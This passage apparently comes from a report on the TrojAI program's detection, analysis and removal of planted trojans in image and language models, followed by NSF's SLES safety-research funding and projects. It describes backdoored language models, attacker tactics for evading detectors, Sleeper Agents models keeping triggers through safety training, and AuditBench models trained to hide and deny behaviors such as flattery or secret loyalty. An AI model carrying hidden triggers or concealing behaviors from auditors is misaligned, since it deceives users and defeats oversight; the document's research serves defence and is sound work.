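| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | – | 0.28 |
| Large language models, October 2024 | Below 0.60 for every detector | – | Above 1.0 |

At least one submission beat the target in every round up to August 2022, but the margins are less certain than they look. In June 2020, for example, the winning log score was 0.22, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about ±0.10. The interval was this wide because there were only 100 holdout models.

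Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition. Their figures support this for text and for the harder object detection round, but not for the September 2022 image round, where weight analysis did much better. They also count as trigger inversion some methods that don't look for a trigger, such as SRI's detector for the lava grid, which measures how each part of the agent's view affects its choice of action. In a clean agent, parts of the view weigh strongly against stepping toward lava. In a trojaned agent, some of that influence is missing, and the detector can pick up the difference on ordinary inputs.

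Before the language model rounds, the weakest results came from cybersecurity. In August 2024, TrojAI tested models that identify the tool used to package a piece of malware. The five best submissions had an average ROC-AUC of 0.72 and an average log score of 0.67, close to the score for always giving a probability of 0.5. The round had 462 hidden models, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the weak results.

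### Overfitting, training settings and transfer

The evaluators tested whether detectors had learned general signs of trojans or only patterns specific to one round's models. They ran each submission from three image rounds, in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, on the models from the other two. Many did much worse on those models than on the ones from their own round. One team, ARM-UCSD, did well on the December models and poorly on both other sets. The Purdue team's detectors generalized better with each round, and its best February submissions also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones.

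In the February round, detectors often did better on the published reference models than on the hidden ones, a sign of overfitting. Three of the Purdue team's early submissions were nearly perfect on the reference models and poor on everything else. The team's next version did worse on the reference models but better on the hidden ones, and met the target. The evaluators found no sign that teams had used their repeated submissions to learn the test set, since scores on the test models were not much better than those on the holdout models.

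The detectors also reacted to details of training that have little to do with trojans. To measure this, the evaluators built a simple decision tree that imitated each detector and calculated how much each setting affected its accuracy. The network design and the source of the data usually made little difference. Other settings made a large one:

- In the August 2022 object detection round, detectors were right about 94 percent of the models trained for fewer than four passes through the data, and about 75 percent of the rest.
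- In the September 2022 image round, accuracy was 76 percent for models with fewer than 15 classes and 87 percent for models with more.
- In the January 2022 text round, accuracy was 86 percent overall for models without one particular kind of phrase trigger and 32 percent for models with it.

The last of these should worry a buyer most, because the attacker chooses the trigger. A detector that averages 84 percent accuracy may still be wrong two times out of three on the kind of trojan the attacker uses.

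Some of these patterns contradict each other. Less accurate models were harder to judge in February 2021, but more accurate ones were harder in September 2022. For the earlier round, the evaluators had only about 300 models to sample roughly 900 million possible combinations of settings, and many settings varied together. The evidence shows that training settings affect detection, but it isn't enough to predict which models a detector will get wrong.

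Detectors were harder to adapt to a new kind of model than to a new round. Reese and colleagues say that the general idea often carried over, but the teams had to do significant work to adapt it. For example, a search that draws polygons on images can't be used on the list of 135 numbers that represents a PDF. Weight analysis is easier to adapt because every network has weights, but its classifier needs new reference models each time. SRI's lava grid detector transferred best, with a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in the July 2023 round and 0.98 on the changed environments of the next round without any tuning. However, the two tasks were similar, since both involved lava on a grid.

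### Combining the teams' detectors

Combining detectors can improve results when they make different mistakes. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory combined the outputs of each team's best submission from the rounds up to August 2022 using bagged trees, a method that fits many decision trees to random samples of the data and averages their predictions. The combination beat the best single detector in every round except August 2020. The log score fell from 0.252 to 0.134 in the March 2021 text round and from 0.322 to 0.228 in the February 2021 image round.

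These gains probably overstate what a buyer would get. The researchers fitted the trees to some of the hidden models, whose labels they knew, and tested them on the rest. A buyer with one suspect model would need a large labeled collection of similar models to do the same. Because the comparison uses the log score, part of the improvement may also come from better-calibrated probabilities rather than better detection. Still, the teams' detectors together clearly provided information that no single detector did.

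Reese and colleagues suggest, as future work, screening every model with weight analysis and running trigger inversion only on the suspicious ones. This would save a lot of computing time and could produce an actual trigger as evidence, but it would miss any trojan that got past the first screen.

### Trojans that work only some of the time

Most TrojAI trojans worked nearly every time the trigger appeared, but an attacker might accept a less reliable one. A trigger that gets malware past a scanner on four attempts out of ten is still useful, and it may be harder to find because trigger inversion looks for patterns that work reliably.

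The evaluators tested this with weaker trojans in two kinds of model. For question-answering models the drop was small, with the median detector losing less than 0.05 in ROC-AUC. For large language models, four detectors that had perfect scores in the April 2024 round varied widely on a small set of weaker trojans, and the worst fell to about chance. The set was too small for the exact ranking of the four to mean much, but it showed that a detector with a perfect score on strong trojans could still do badly on weaker ones.

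### Perfect scores on an unsolved problem

Reese and colleagues write that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Yet the same report lists a ROC-AUC of 1.00 for two teams, Purdue and SRI, in the April 2024 language-model round. Both can be true because of how the winning methods worked.

Trying every possible trigger in a large language model is infeasible. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows about 6 × 10⁴⁴ triggers that are ten tokens long. Purdue's BAIT searches for the planted output instead. Suppose the trigger makes a model write "Michael! He is the best!" whatever the user asked. Training has linked the words of that sentence so strongly that, given the first one, the model tends to produce the rest even without the trigger.

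BAIT takes a set of ordinary prompts, adds one candidate token as the start of the answer, and checks which next tokens the model gives the highest probability. In a clean model, the continuation depends on the prompt. If the same continuation is highly probable across unrelated prompts, BAIT has probably found a planted sentence. It repeats this for every token in the vocabulary, so it tests about 30,000 starting points instead of searching through 6 × 10⁴⁴ triggers. Because a limited set of prompts gives noisy estimates, BAIT follows several likely continuations at each step and drops those where the model's predictions are too uncertain.

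SRI used a related clue. Its detector calculates how much a passage's beginning raises the probability that the model assigns to its ending. A rare phrase that the model completes with high confidence is probably memorized, which made the planted phrases in the April round easy to spot.

The April result is very unlikely to be luck. If half of the 12 hidden models had trojans, a random ranking would put all six above the clean ones once in 924 tries. Purdue also tested BAIT on 125 language models, including the 12 from the TrojAI round and three OpenAI-hosted models whose weights are not public. BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, against 0.61 for five older search methods adapted to the task. In all of these tests, however, the attacker had planted a fixed sentence or command that BAIT could recover.

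An attacker can vary a trojan's wording, as the evaluators did in their later advertising trojan, so that there is no single sentence to reconstruct. Reese and colleagues also describe trojans that respond to a topic, such as computer science, instead of to particular words. A search over strings of words could find thousands of phrases that set off such a trojan, though none of them would be the trigger itself.

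The October 2024 round tested the detectors on 136 hidden language models, more than eleven times as many as in April. Every submission had a ROC-AUC below 0.6 and a log score above 1.0, so a program that output 0.5 for every model would have had a better log score than any of them.

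## What did TrojAI learn about model internals, natural trojans and removal?

TrojAI's evaluators could usually detect when a trojan in a language model was about to act by applying a simple formula to the model's internal state, but they needed the trigger to build the formula. They also found clean models that most detectors mistook for trojaned ones, and it remains unclear whether those models had real weaknesses. Removing trojans worked well on image classifiers but hardly at all on large language models.

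### Linear probes

When a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe is a formula that sorts these lists into two groups. Reese and colleagues describe a version that needs only averages:

Score = (μ₁ − μ₀) · a

Here μ₁ is the average list for prompts that set off the trojan, μ₀ is the average for prompts that did not, and a is the list for a new prompt. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. Suppose each list had only two numbers, with μ₁ = (3, 1) and μ₀ = (1, 2). The difference μ₁ − μ₀ is (2, −1), so μ₁ scores 5 and μ₀ scores 0. A new prompt with activations (2.5, 1) scores 4 and probably set off the trojan, while one with (1.2, 1.8) scores 0.6 and probably didn't.

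The evaluators built a probe for every layer and every trojan in 40 models trained for the April 2024 language-model round. They used the activations at the last token of each prompt. Half of the prompts ended with the trigger, and these counted as positive only if the model then wrote the planted response within 50 tokens.

A probe could do well on this test just by recognizing the trigger's last word, so in one version of the experiment the clean prompts also ended with that word. Probes on the model's raw input then did no better than guessing, but by about the fourth of 32 layers most had reached their highest accuracy. By that point the model had apparently combined the trigger's words into one signal. Each layer adds its results to a running total carried through the network, so a signal that appears early tends to remain in later layers.

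Choosing the best layer for each trojan gave a mean ROC-AUC of 0.935. Here ROC-AUC measures how well the probe ranks prompts, whereas in the leaderboard figures it measured how well a detector ranked models. The result depended heavily on how the evaluators had planted the trojan. The mean was 0.998 when the planted response came directly after the trigger in the training examples, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. In the second case, the model may still be writing ordinary text when the probe takes its reading, which would leave less to detect.

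Later studies also found triggers in the early layers. They used Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers had planted harmless trojans that switch the output to another language. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) places the trigger signal 7.5 to 25 percent of the way through models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, a range that includes TrojAI's fourth layer, at 12.5 percent. The same study found that the trojans and the model's normal handling of language share many attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Removing those heads could therefore damage the model's ordinary use of French.

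*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced a nine-token Latin trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. Attention heads gathered the trigger into the last token's activations within the first 10 to 20 percent of the layers. The signal then traveled in a form that the model's ordinary language processing doesn't use, so a defense that searched the middle layers for signs of French would miss it.

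All of this work started from a known trigger. Training a probe requires labeled examples of prompts that set off the trojan, which a buyer would have only after finding the trojan. The evaluators' probes are therefore more useful for monitoring a model with a known trojan than for inspecting an unfamiliar one.

Probes built without the trigger may also work. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites tests on models like those in the Sleeper Agents experiment. Probes built from generic pairs of contrasting examples detected when such a model was about to misbehave, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. But these probes have nothing to detect until somebody supplies the trigger, so although they can protect a model in use, they can't rule out a trojan before purchase.

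The evaluators found the same limit when they studied attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a trojaned Llama 2 model, the response drew heavily on the trigger, "CalatheaOrnata", a houseplant's name written without the space. A Gemma 2 model whose trigger was "thick" gave that word more attention than a clean copy did, in a test of only five prompts. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that attention also concentrates on triggers in BERT, an older type of language model, and that it looks normal when the trigger is absent.

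### Sparse autoencoders

A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Its training penalizes it for using many entries at once and for failing to reconstruct the original activations from them. Each entry is called a feature, and many features correspond to recognizable ideas. The training needs no labels, so in principle the autoencoder could learn a feature for a trojan that nobody knew about.

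The evaluators tried this on two question-answering models from the August 2023 round. One was clean, and the other gave "playfully" as its answer whenever that word appeared in the text. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features for each of the 12 layers. Some features had a clear meaning, such as one for words about quantity and another for words about the past.

If the autoencoder had learned a trojan feature, "playfully" should have changed the set of active features more in the trojaned model than in the clean one. To test this, the evaluators compared ordinary Wikipedia passages with passages containing "playfully", and used the harmless word "talkative" as a control. They measured overlap by dividing the number of features active in both sets of passages by the number active in at least one. For example, if 30 features are active in both and 50 in at least one, the overlap is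 0.6.

In several layers, the overlap was lower in the trojaned model. But it was also lower when neither set of passages contained the trigger, so the two models differed in other ways and the evaluators could not attribute the lower overlap to the trojan.

The experiment would have missed some trojan features. The evaluators recorded features only at neutral words in each passage, such as "2024" or "Pittsburgh", so a feature active only at "playfully" would not have counted. The autoencoder also learned from ordinary text, where one rare word contributes almost nothing to the reconstruction error. Reese and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the trojan to guide the training, but a buyer with an unfamiliar model would not have that knowledge.

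Researchers have since made more progress in cases where they already know the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders on the Gaperon models to separate features that recognize the trigger from features that pass the signal on or reflect the output language. Switching off selected features suppressed the planted behavior, and switching on trigger-related features made the model continue prompts without the trigger in the target language, mainly when that language was French.

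*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) discusses using a crosscoder when the trigger is unknown. A crosscoder is an autoencoder that learns one shared set of features for a base model and its fine-tuned version. This is meant to make anything added by fine-tuning, including a trojan, stand out. The method requires access to the base model, which the 2019 TrojAI rules did not allow.

Other recent methods recover the trigger without explaining how the model uses it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranked every token in the vocabulary by a statistic calculated from the weights alone. One of the trigger's tokens ranked first for all 14 ordinary trojans. The models were small, with a few hundred million parameters. In eight models trained to evade the method, individual parts of the network still revealed the trigger, but it no longer ranked first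 overall.

Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, tries to make a model repeat the poisoned examples it memorized and looks for text those examples share. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted response and none of 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20 percent. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context, which were among those that most worried TrojAI's evaluators.

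### Turning a trigger into a picture

For images, trigger inversion often produces a smear of color that makes the model misclassify but that a person can't interpret. Evaluators at the Software Engineering Institute built a tool called FEUD (Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion) to turn these smears into recognizable pictures. It first searches for a patch that moves the model's prediction toward the target class, while avoiding patches that look like that class. A second model describes the patch, and an image generator uses the description to redraw the patch to look more like a natural image.

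The evaluators entered FEUD in a 2024 contest that used an image classifier with 16 planted trojans, four of them secret (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*). For each of the other 12, the organizers showed the contestants' pictures or captions to 100 people, who tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time.

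FEUD came second among the featured entries. From its pictures, 92 percent of people identified a clownfish and 88 percent a sandwich, but only 5 percent identified wood grain and 3 percent an apple, which FEUD had described as a "blue and green object" in someone's hands. The average over the 12 triggers was about 45 percent, a little below the 49 percent the best method reached in an earlier study.

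FEUD's average combines very different results for two kinds of trigger. Four of the triggers were styles, meaning that the whole image took on a texture such as wood grain or elephant skin. FEUD's recognition rate averaged 12.5 percent for these, the same as guessing, and 61 percent for the other eight. Most other entries also did poorly on style triggers. Casper and colleagues suggest that current tools may be unable to interpret these triggers, or that people may be unable to recognize them.

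FEUD also identified three of the four secret triggers, and two other entries identified all four. This is better evidence that such tools could help an investigator, because the contestants had no list of eight answers to choose from. They still knew that the model had trojans, which a buyer would not know.

### Natural trojans

A model that classifies satellite images might learn to associate soccer fields with schools. An army could then build a soccer field on a base, and the model might classify the base as a school even though nobody had tampered with its training. Reese and colleagues call such a weakness a natural trojan, or more cautiously a natural vulnerability, because "trojan" implies intent.

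The evaluators first looked for natural trojans among the detectors' mistakes. For each round, they took each team's best detector and listed the clean models that at least half of these detectors misclassified. In most of the first 12 rounds, they listed between 4 and 14 percent of the clean models. Over all 12 rounds, they listed 126 of 1,730, or about 7 percent.

These 126 models are only candidates. The evaluators selected them because detectors had misclassified them, which doesn't show that they had an exploitable weakness. The candidates tended to have had more adversarial training than other clean models. The organizers had introduced this training in the third round partly to reduce false alarms, so it may have had the opposite effect on some models. In another round, half of the candidates had been trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one of 11 possible data sets. But detectors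 correctly classified many models with the same settings, and the evaluators tested so many settings that some differences could be due to chance.

They then searched directly for weaknesses, looking for patches that would make models from the September 2022 image round misread a traffic sign. Large patches worked on clean and trojaned models alike because they became the most prominent thing in the picture, so the informative comparison used patches about as small as the planted triggers. Some of these worked on clean models, but less reliably than the planted triggers, which worked nearly every time. On trojaned models, the search sometimes rediscovered the planted trigger. When those cases were excluded, trojaned and clean models were about equally easy to fool.

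Reese and colleagues conclude from the patch experiment that natural weaknesses did not seem to interfere with the program's scores, but in their closing chapter they write that such weaknesses often led to false positives. The experiment can't settle this, because it used a round in which only one of the 108 clean test models was a candidate. It showed that clean models have exploitable weaknesses, but not that these weaknesses caused the false positives.

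A third approach measured whether changing one circumstance, such as the time of day, changes a model's error rate for a given class. The score compares the error rates p and p′ in two groups of n and n′ images, where p* is the error rate for both groups together:

z = (p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′))

Suppose a model misclassifies 20 of 200 military bases photographed between 8 and 9 in the morning, and 320 of 800 photographed at other times. The error rates are 10 and 40 percent, and the z-score of the difference is about −8, far too large to be chance. For a real satellite-image model, the evaluators found a z-score of −14.3 for military facilities in that hour. However, they had searched many time windows for the largest difference. They also had to assume that the time of day was independent of anything else that affects the image. If satellites photograph certain regions at certain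 hours, the region could explain the difference instead.

The evaluators proposed checking whether models with higher scores also cause more false alarms, but left this for future work. They have no comparable figures for large language models. Their chapter on natural trojans in those models analyzes only planted triggers, in the attention experiments described above.

Whether flagging a natural trojan is a mistake depends on what the detector gives the user. TrojAI counted every alarm on a clean model as an error, which was fair for a program about attacks. But if trigger inversion produces a sticker that makes the model misread stop signs as speed limit signs nine times out of ten, a car using that model is unsafe whether or not anyone planted the trojan, and the buyer can confirm this by printing the sticker and testing it. Weight analysis gives the buyer no trigger to test, so a false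 alarm may lead them to reject a good model or accuse an honest supplier.

Whether a trojan was planted or arose naturally still affects how the buyer should respond. Someone who planted one trojan knows how to trigger it and may have planted others, so the buyer should also distrust the supplier's other models. Better training data may be enough to fix a natural trojan.

### Removing a trojan

Some defenses leave the model unchanged and check or alter its inputs. Peraton's researchers slightly altered clean inputs in many ways, recorded how the model's outputs varied, and rejected any new input that produced an unusual pattern. Boston University's researchers tried to remove triggers by blurring the images, because small triggers tend to have sharp edges. Blurring should be much less effective against a trigger that changes the color of the whole picture.

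Other methods change the weights. Pruning switches off neurons that the trojan seems to depend on, and fine-tuning trains the model further on clean examples. SEAM, a method from Peraton and Indiana University Bloomington, first trains the model on clean images with random labels, so that it forgets both its original task and the trojan. It then retrains the model on its original task with a small set of correctly labeled images.

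In distillation, developers train a new model to imitate the suspect one on clean examples. These examples don't contain the trigger, so the new model has little chance to learn the trojan. The program manager told SIGNAL Media that distillation into a smaller model was "a pretty reliable mitigation" for some triggers.

The program scored these methods by fidelity, which is the share of the trojan's success removed multiplied by the share of normal accuracy kept. For a clean model, the first share counts as 1, so the score falls only if the treatment lowers the model's normal accuracy.

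SRI International had the best reported result on images. Its software compares the activations for a new image with those for 300 reference images and corrects any that look trojaned. With this correction, triggers worked only 7 percent of the time in the June 2024 round, and accuracy on ordinary images was 96 percent for trojaned models and 98 percent for clean ones. Reese and colleagues give the fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another, and the lower figure fits their other numbers better. If the triggers and the classifiers had both been nearly perfect beforehand, fidelity would be 0.93 × 0.96, or 0.89, for trojaned models and 0.98 for clean ones, which averages 0.94 with equal numbers of each. Simple pruning had a fidelity of only 0.52 and left the clean models with 51 percent accuracy.

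SRI had trained its software on 288 labeled models from an earlier traffic-sign round and on examples of their triggers. The software did worse when the reference images came from a different kind of data. In a separate test, using such images raised the triggers' success rate from 18 to 29 percent.

The October 2024 round on language models was much harder. Under the rules on NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024* page, teams had two practice models, one clean and one trojaned. Their software had an hour to treat each of 21 hidden models without seeing any of the test prompts. The planted triggers worked about 50, 80 or 95 percent of the time.

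The best submission had a fidelity of 0.52, only 0.09 more than software that did nothing would score. Judging by the leaderboard averages, 12 of the hidden models had trojans and 9 were clean. Software that did nothing would score 0 on the first group and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.43. After the best submission's treatment, triggers still worked 66 percent of the time. One of SRI's submissions reduced this to 41 percent, but its treated models scored 25 percent on MMLU, the same as random guessing among four options.

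Results were better in a later contest, the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), where the winning team scored 91 out of 100 overall and from 76 to 96 on six tasks. The score is the geometric mean of usefulness and trojan removal, so squaring 0.91 gives about 0.83, a figure more comparable to fidelity. The contest used its own models and measures, so the gap between 0.52 and 0.83 is at best a rough sign of progress.

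None of these scores can show that a particular model is clean. The evaluators could measure the remaining success rate because they had planted the triggers, but a buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate that part of the score. Even if the buyer finds a trigger and removes its effect, the model may have others, since TrojAI put up to four in a single image classifier. Further training may not remove a trojan either. The Sleeper Agents models kept theirs through ordinary safety training, although *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a more specialized form of training that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger.

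Certified methods rely on a proof instead of a test. In randomized smoothing, one such method, developers add random noise during training so that no small change to an input can affect the result much. They can then calculate a size below which no trigger, known or unknown, can change the model's answer. The proof doesn't cover larger triggers, which may well include a sticky note. The method also requires control over the training, which TrojAI assumed the buyer did not have. Reese and colleagues list removal with provable guarantees among the unsolved problems.

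### Explanations for human operators

Reese and colleagues end the final report by calling for methods whose findings human operators can interpret, to guide repairs and the design of better defenses. The 2019 rules, by contrast, excluded methods that relied on a person to read an explanation. FEUD and the sparse autoencoder experiments came from the evaluators, who weren't competing for a score.

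Later research has tested how much such tools help an investigator. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviors, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and to deny them when asked. The investigator was an AI agent that could chat with each model and use one additional tool. It made ten guesses about the hidden behavior and succeeded if any was right.

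The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of its investigations with chat alone. The most useful tool raised this to 58 percent without using the model's internals. It had another AI write many varied openings for the target model to continue. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit. Some other tools that use the model's internals helped, but mainly on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it. These tools made almost no difference on models trained on example conversations.

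Part of the problem was how the agent used its tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence when tested separately, but the agent used them too little, couldn't distinguish the evidence from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion from it. A human expert might do better. The hidden behaviors were mostly general tendencies without a fixed trigger, so the results may not apply to trojans.

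The 56 models were versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Sheshadri and colleagues also released smaller models with the same hidden behaviors, built on Qwen 3 14B. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a limited set of parameters worked on all seven of the smaller models tested. The method's developers had screened 13 models and kept only those that showed their hidden behavior on more than half of the prompts designed to bring it out, and much more often than an ordinary model did.

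## What did the NSF program ask for, fund and produce?

TrojAI's evaluators ended by calling for explanations that people could use. NSF had invited such research in 2023, but few SLES projects seem to have pursued it. None of NSF's short summaries of the first 11 projects mentions examining a model's internal workings, and most of the projects concern robots, vehicles, power systems or reinforcement learning. Among nine other projects that NSF probably funded in 2024, only one clearly studies what a model's weights contain.

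### The safety claims NSF wanted

NSF objected that a good score on a fixed set of test examples gives only limited assurance about conditions the set doesn't contain. It also said that verifying a system for every possible input "may be difficult, if not impossible". As a compromise, it suggested that researchers generate test data systematically from "realistic (yet appropriately pessimistic) operating environments". For a self-driving car, this could mean varying the rain, the light and other drivers' behavior step by step in a simulator, with more storms than in a normal year.

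Safety claims also had to be end-to-end, which usually means that they cover the whole system. For a self-driving car, an end-to-end claim would be that on a dry road, at up to 50 kilometers an hour, the car stops at least a meter short of any pedestrian who steps out more than 30 meters ahead. "The camera recognizes 99 percent of pedestrians" covers only one component, and errors accumulate across components. If the camera, the route planner and the brakes each work 99 percent of the time and fail independently, all three work at once only about 97 percent of the time.

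As evidence, NSF accepted mathematical proof or analysis backed by experiments. It also wanted better ways to monitor systems after deployment, since designers can't test for hazards they haven't thought of.

NSF listed interpretability near the end of the program's aims, writing that safety "may" call for such research "in some instances". Researchers would reverse-engineer a trained model to find unexpected behavior that black-box testing alone would miss. NSF also mentioned methods for improving a system by changing its internal logic directly. But it did not mention a model's internals in any of its six requirements for proposals, so an applicant could meet them all while treating the neural network as a black box.

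### What NSF excluded

The NSF program excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. This ruled out TrojAI's whole subject, so a method for finding planted triggers didn't qualify.

NSF also excluded projects whose main route to safety was better performance on ordinary measures. For example, raising a pedestrian detector's accuracy on a standard test from 95 to 97 percent might prevent accidents, but NSF would not have funded that work under SLES because the safety gain would be only a side effect. Applying existing machine-learning methods to a new problem was not enough either. Applicants had to address a safety characteristic such as robustness, uncertainty or rare but severe failures.

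These rules kept SLES from funding general machine learning research. They probably also discouraged some interpretability research. A researcher who wants to know what a network has learned, but has no particular failure in mind, would struggle to state in advance which end-to-end safety property the work would establish.

### The four required sections

NSF returned a proposal without review if it lacked any of four labeled sections. For a delivery robot that learns to cross a crowded hospital lobby, they might have contained the following:

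- Under "Components", the applicants would describe the robot's learned parts, such as its camera model and its steering controller, and explain why those parts suit the task.
- Under "Rationale", they would state in plain language what safety means for the whole robot, for example that it never touches a person while moving faster than walking pace, and why this matters.
- Under "Safety Plan", they would list the conditions the claim depends on, such as a dry floor and working brakes, and describe at least partly automated techniques for establishing how far the robot has the claimed property.
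- Under "Validation", they would explain how simulations, prototypes and tests on a real or scaled-down robot would show that those techniques work.

NSF required applicants to disclose the assumptions behind their safety guarantees, and peer reviewers had to judge whether those assumptions were reasonable. A guarantee is less useful when its assumptions are unrealistic. If applicants assume that nobody in a hospital lobby ever changes direction, they can prove that a robot is safe there but learn almost nothing about its safety in a real hospital.

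NSF said it would consider the program a success if developers of future systems could explain informally why their systems were safe in unpredictable environments and support the explanation with rigorous evidence. NSF set no date, baseline or measure for this demanding standard. TrojAI's managers could check whether a detector's log score was below 0.347, but checking NSF's standard would require studying how developers justify their systems' safety years later and working out how much of any improvement was due to SLES.

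### Grant sizes and the first-round budget

NSF planned to spend $20 million over fiscal years 2023 and 2024, on about nine awards a year. Open Philanthropy's recommended $5 million equals a quarter of that sum. Applicants could request one of two kinds of grant:

| | Foundation project | Synergy project |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum budget | $800,000 | $1.5 million |
| Maximum length | 3 years | 4 years |
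| Awards planned per deadline | Up to 5 | Up to 4 |
| Test on an actual learning-enabled system | Optional | Required |

Five Foundation projects and four Synergy projects at their maximum budgets cost exactly $10 million, the planned budget for each year. Averaged over its full term, a Foundation grant pays at most about $267,000 a year and a Synergy grant at most $375,000. Some teams had to divide that among two or three universities.

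In the first round, NSF funded 11 projects with $10.9 million, slightly more than it had planned. The announcement doesn't give the split between Foundation and Synergy grants, but at least three must have been Synergy grants. Eleven Foundation grants would total at most $8.8 million, and replacing one with a Synergy grant raises that maximum by $700,000. Eight Foundation grants and three Synergy grants, all at the maximum, would total exactly $10.9 million.

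### The 11 projects

The groups below overlap, since robots often learn through reinforcement learning.

| Subject | Institutions | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and vehicles | Princeton | Monitor a robot or car and intervene when it is about to do something unsafe |
| | University of Virginia | Find rare traffic situations in which self-driving software fails, and correct the software |
| | Illinois and South Carolina | Let autonomous systems adapt safely to unexpected changes and obstacles |
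| | Pennsylvania and Berkeley | Use what a robot encounters after deployment to improve its design |
| | Nebraska and Augusta | Measure how safe an autonomous system is and check it against precise rules |
| Reinforcement learning | Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State | Provide safety guarantees by learning the full range of possible outcomes |
| | Pennsylvania | Train systems that rely on sensors to meet stated safety constraints |
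| Power systems | Virginia Tech and Berkeley | Keep learned systems safe during rare events |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Wisconsin-Madison | Detect data unlike the data a model learned from |
| Generative AI | Harvard | Deploy systems like ChatGPT with mathematical assurance about their behavior |
| | UCLA and Illinois | Check and enforce safety rules in AI that generates output step by step |

NSF's call listed health care, criminal justice and finance as areas where learned systems needed to be safe, but none of the 11 summaries focuses on any of them.

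### Controllers, supervisors and safety margins

The Illinois and South Carolina project builds on an engineering design called Simplex. A complex controller that nobody has fully verified normally runs the system, while a simpler, trusted controller stands by. A decision rule switches to the trusted controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller could no longer keep it safe. This lets an unreliable learned controller run the system safely, as long as the switching rule is correct and acts in time. Tucker reports that Naira Hovakimyan of Illinois leads the project with colleagues in computer science and electrical engineering.

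Its title, "Guaranteed Tubes", refers to safety margins around a planned path. If a drone's planned path stays at least a meter from every wall and the designers can prove that the drone never strays more than 60 centimeters from the path, the drone can't hit a wall. Finding such a margin is hard when the drone is still learning. If the wind is stronger than the designers assumed in their proof, the drone may leave the tube.

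The Nebraska and Augusta researchers work on stating safety rules precisely and checking them. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* describes methods that give both a yes-or-no answer and a numerical measure. Suppose a learned controller keeps a car an average of 3 meters behind the next one, with uncertainty of up to 3 meters either way. A yes-or-no check of whether the gap always exceeds 1 meter returns no, because the gap could shrink to zero. But if the deviations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 meter, cut off at 3 meters on each side, the gap exceeds 1 meter about 98 percent of the time.

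For this purpose, the team is developing a formal language called probabilistic star temporal logic, according to the abstract reproduced by the grant-search service FindGrants. Temporal logic adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, so a rule can cover a whole journey. The "stars" are compact descriptions of all the states a system might be in, and the probabilistic version also describes how likely those states are. The team plans to test its tools on small-scale autonomous racing cars called F1Tenth cars.

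This kind of checking uses a network's weights to calculate what it can do, so it isn't black-box testing. But it doesn't explain what the network has learned, and someone first has to write down the rule to check, so it would miss any behavior that nobody thought to write a rule about.

The University of Virginia project, CRASH, uses reinforcement learning to train an opponent to create rare but realistic traffic situations in which self-driving software fails. The researchers then improve the software so that it doesn't repeat the failure. NSF could fund this despite excluding adversaries, because the opponent is a testing tool and the situations it creates can happen without anyone intending harm.

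### Learning from a slip

In the University of Pennsylvania and Berkeley project, "end-to-end" has a different meaning. Lead researcher Nikolai Matni says in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) that some people use the term for a guarantee covering a full system, while his team uses it for the whole process of designing a system, deploying it and learning from what happens.

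During design, the team trains a robot in many randomly varied environments and also looks for the worst conditions it could plausibly meet. After deployment, the robot should recognize situations outside its training, then balance staying safe against collecting information about them. The team uses that information in the next design, and Matni expects to lose a few robots in the process.

His example is a four-legged robot that usually walks on flat ground. The designers learn little from a thousand more steps on flat ground, but one slip on an oily patch can help them prevent the next. The team wants a mathematical theory of which data are most useful for safety, and plans to test it with a four-legged robot in a search-and-rescue exercise over unpredictable terrain.

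This approach makes sense when failures do little damage and designers can learn from each one. But it provides a different kind of assurance from a guarantee given before deployment, since the robot may have to fail before the designers learn about a hazard. Power grid operators can't accept grid failures as a way to discover hazards, so the Virginia Tech and Berkeley project includes stress tests of rare events for power systems.

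### Guarding against bad outcomes

Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for the highest average reward, which can hide a rare disaster. Suppose one way of driving a robot earns 8 points every time. Another earns 10 points in 99 runs out of 100, but in the other run the robot crashes and loses 90 points. The second averages 9 points, so a system that compares only averages will choose it.

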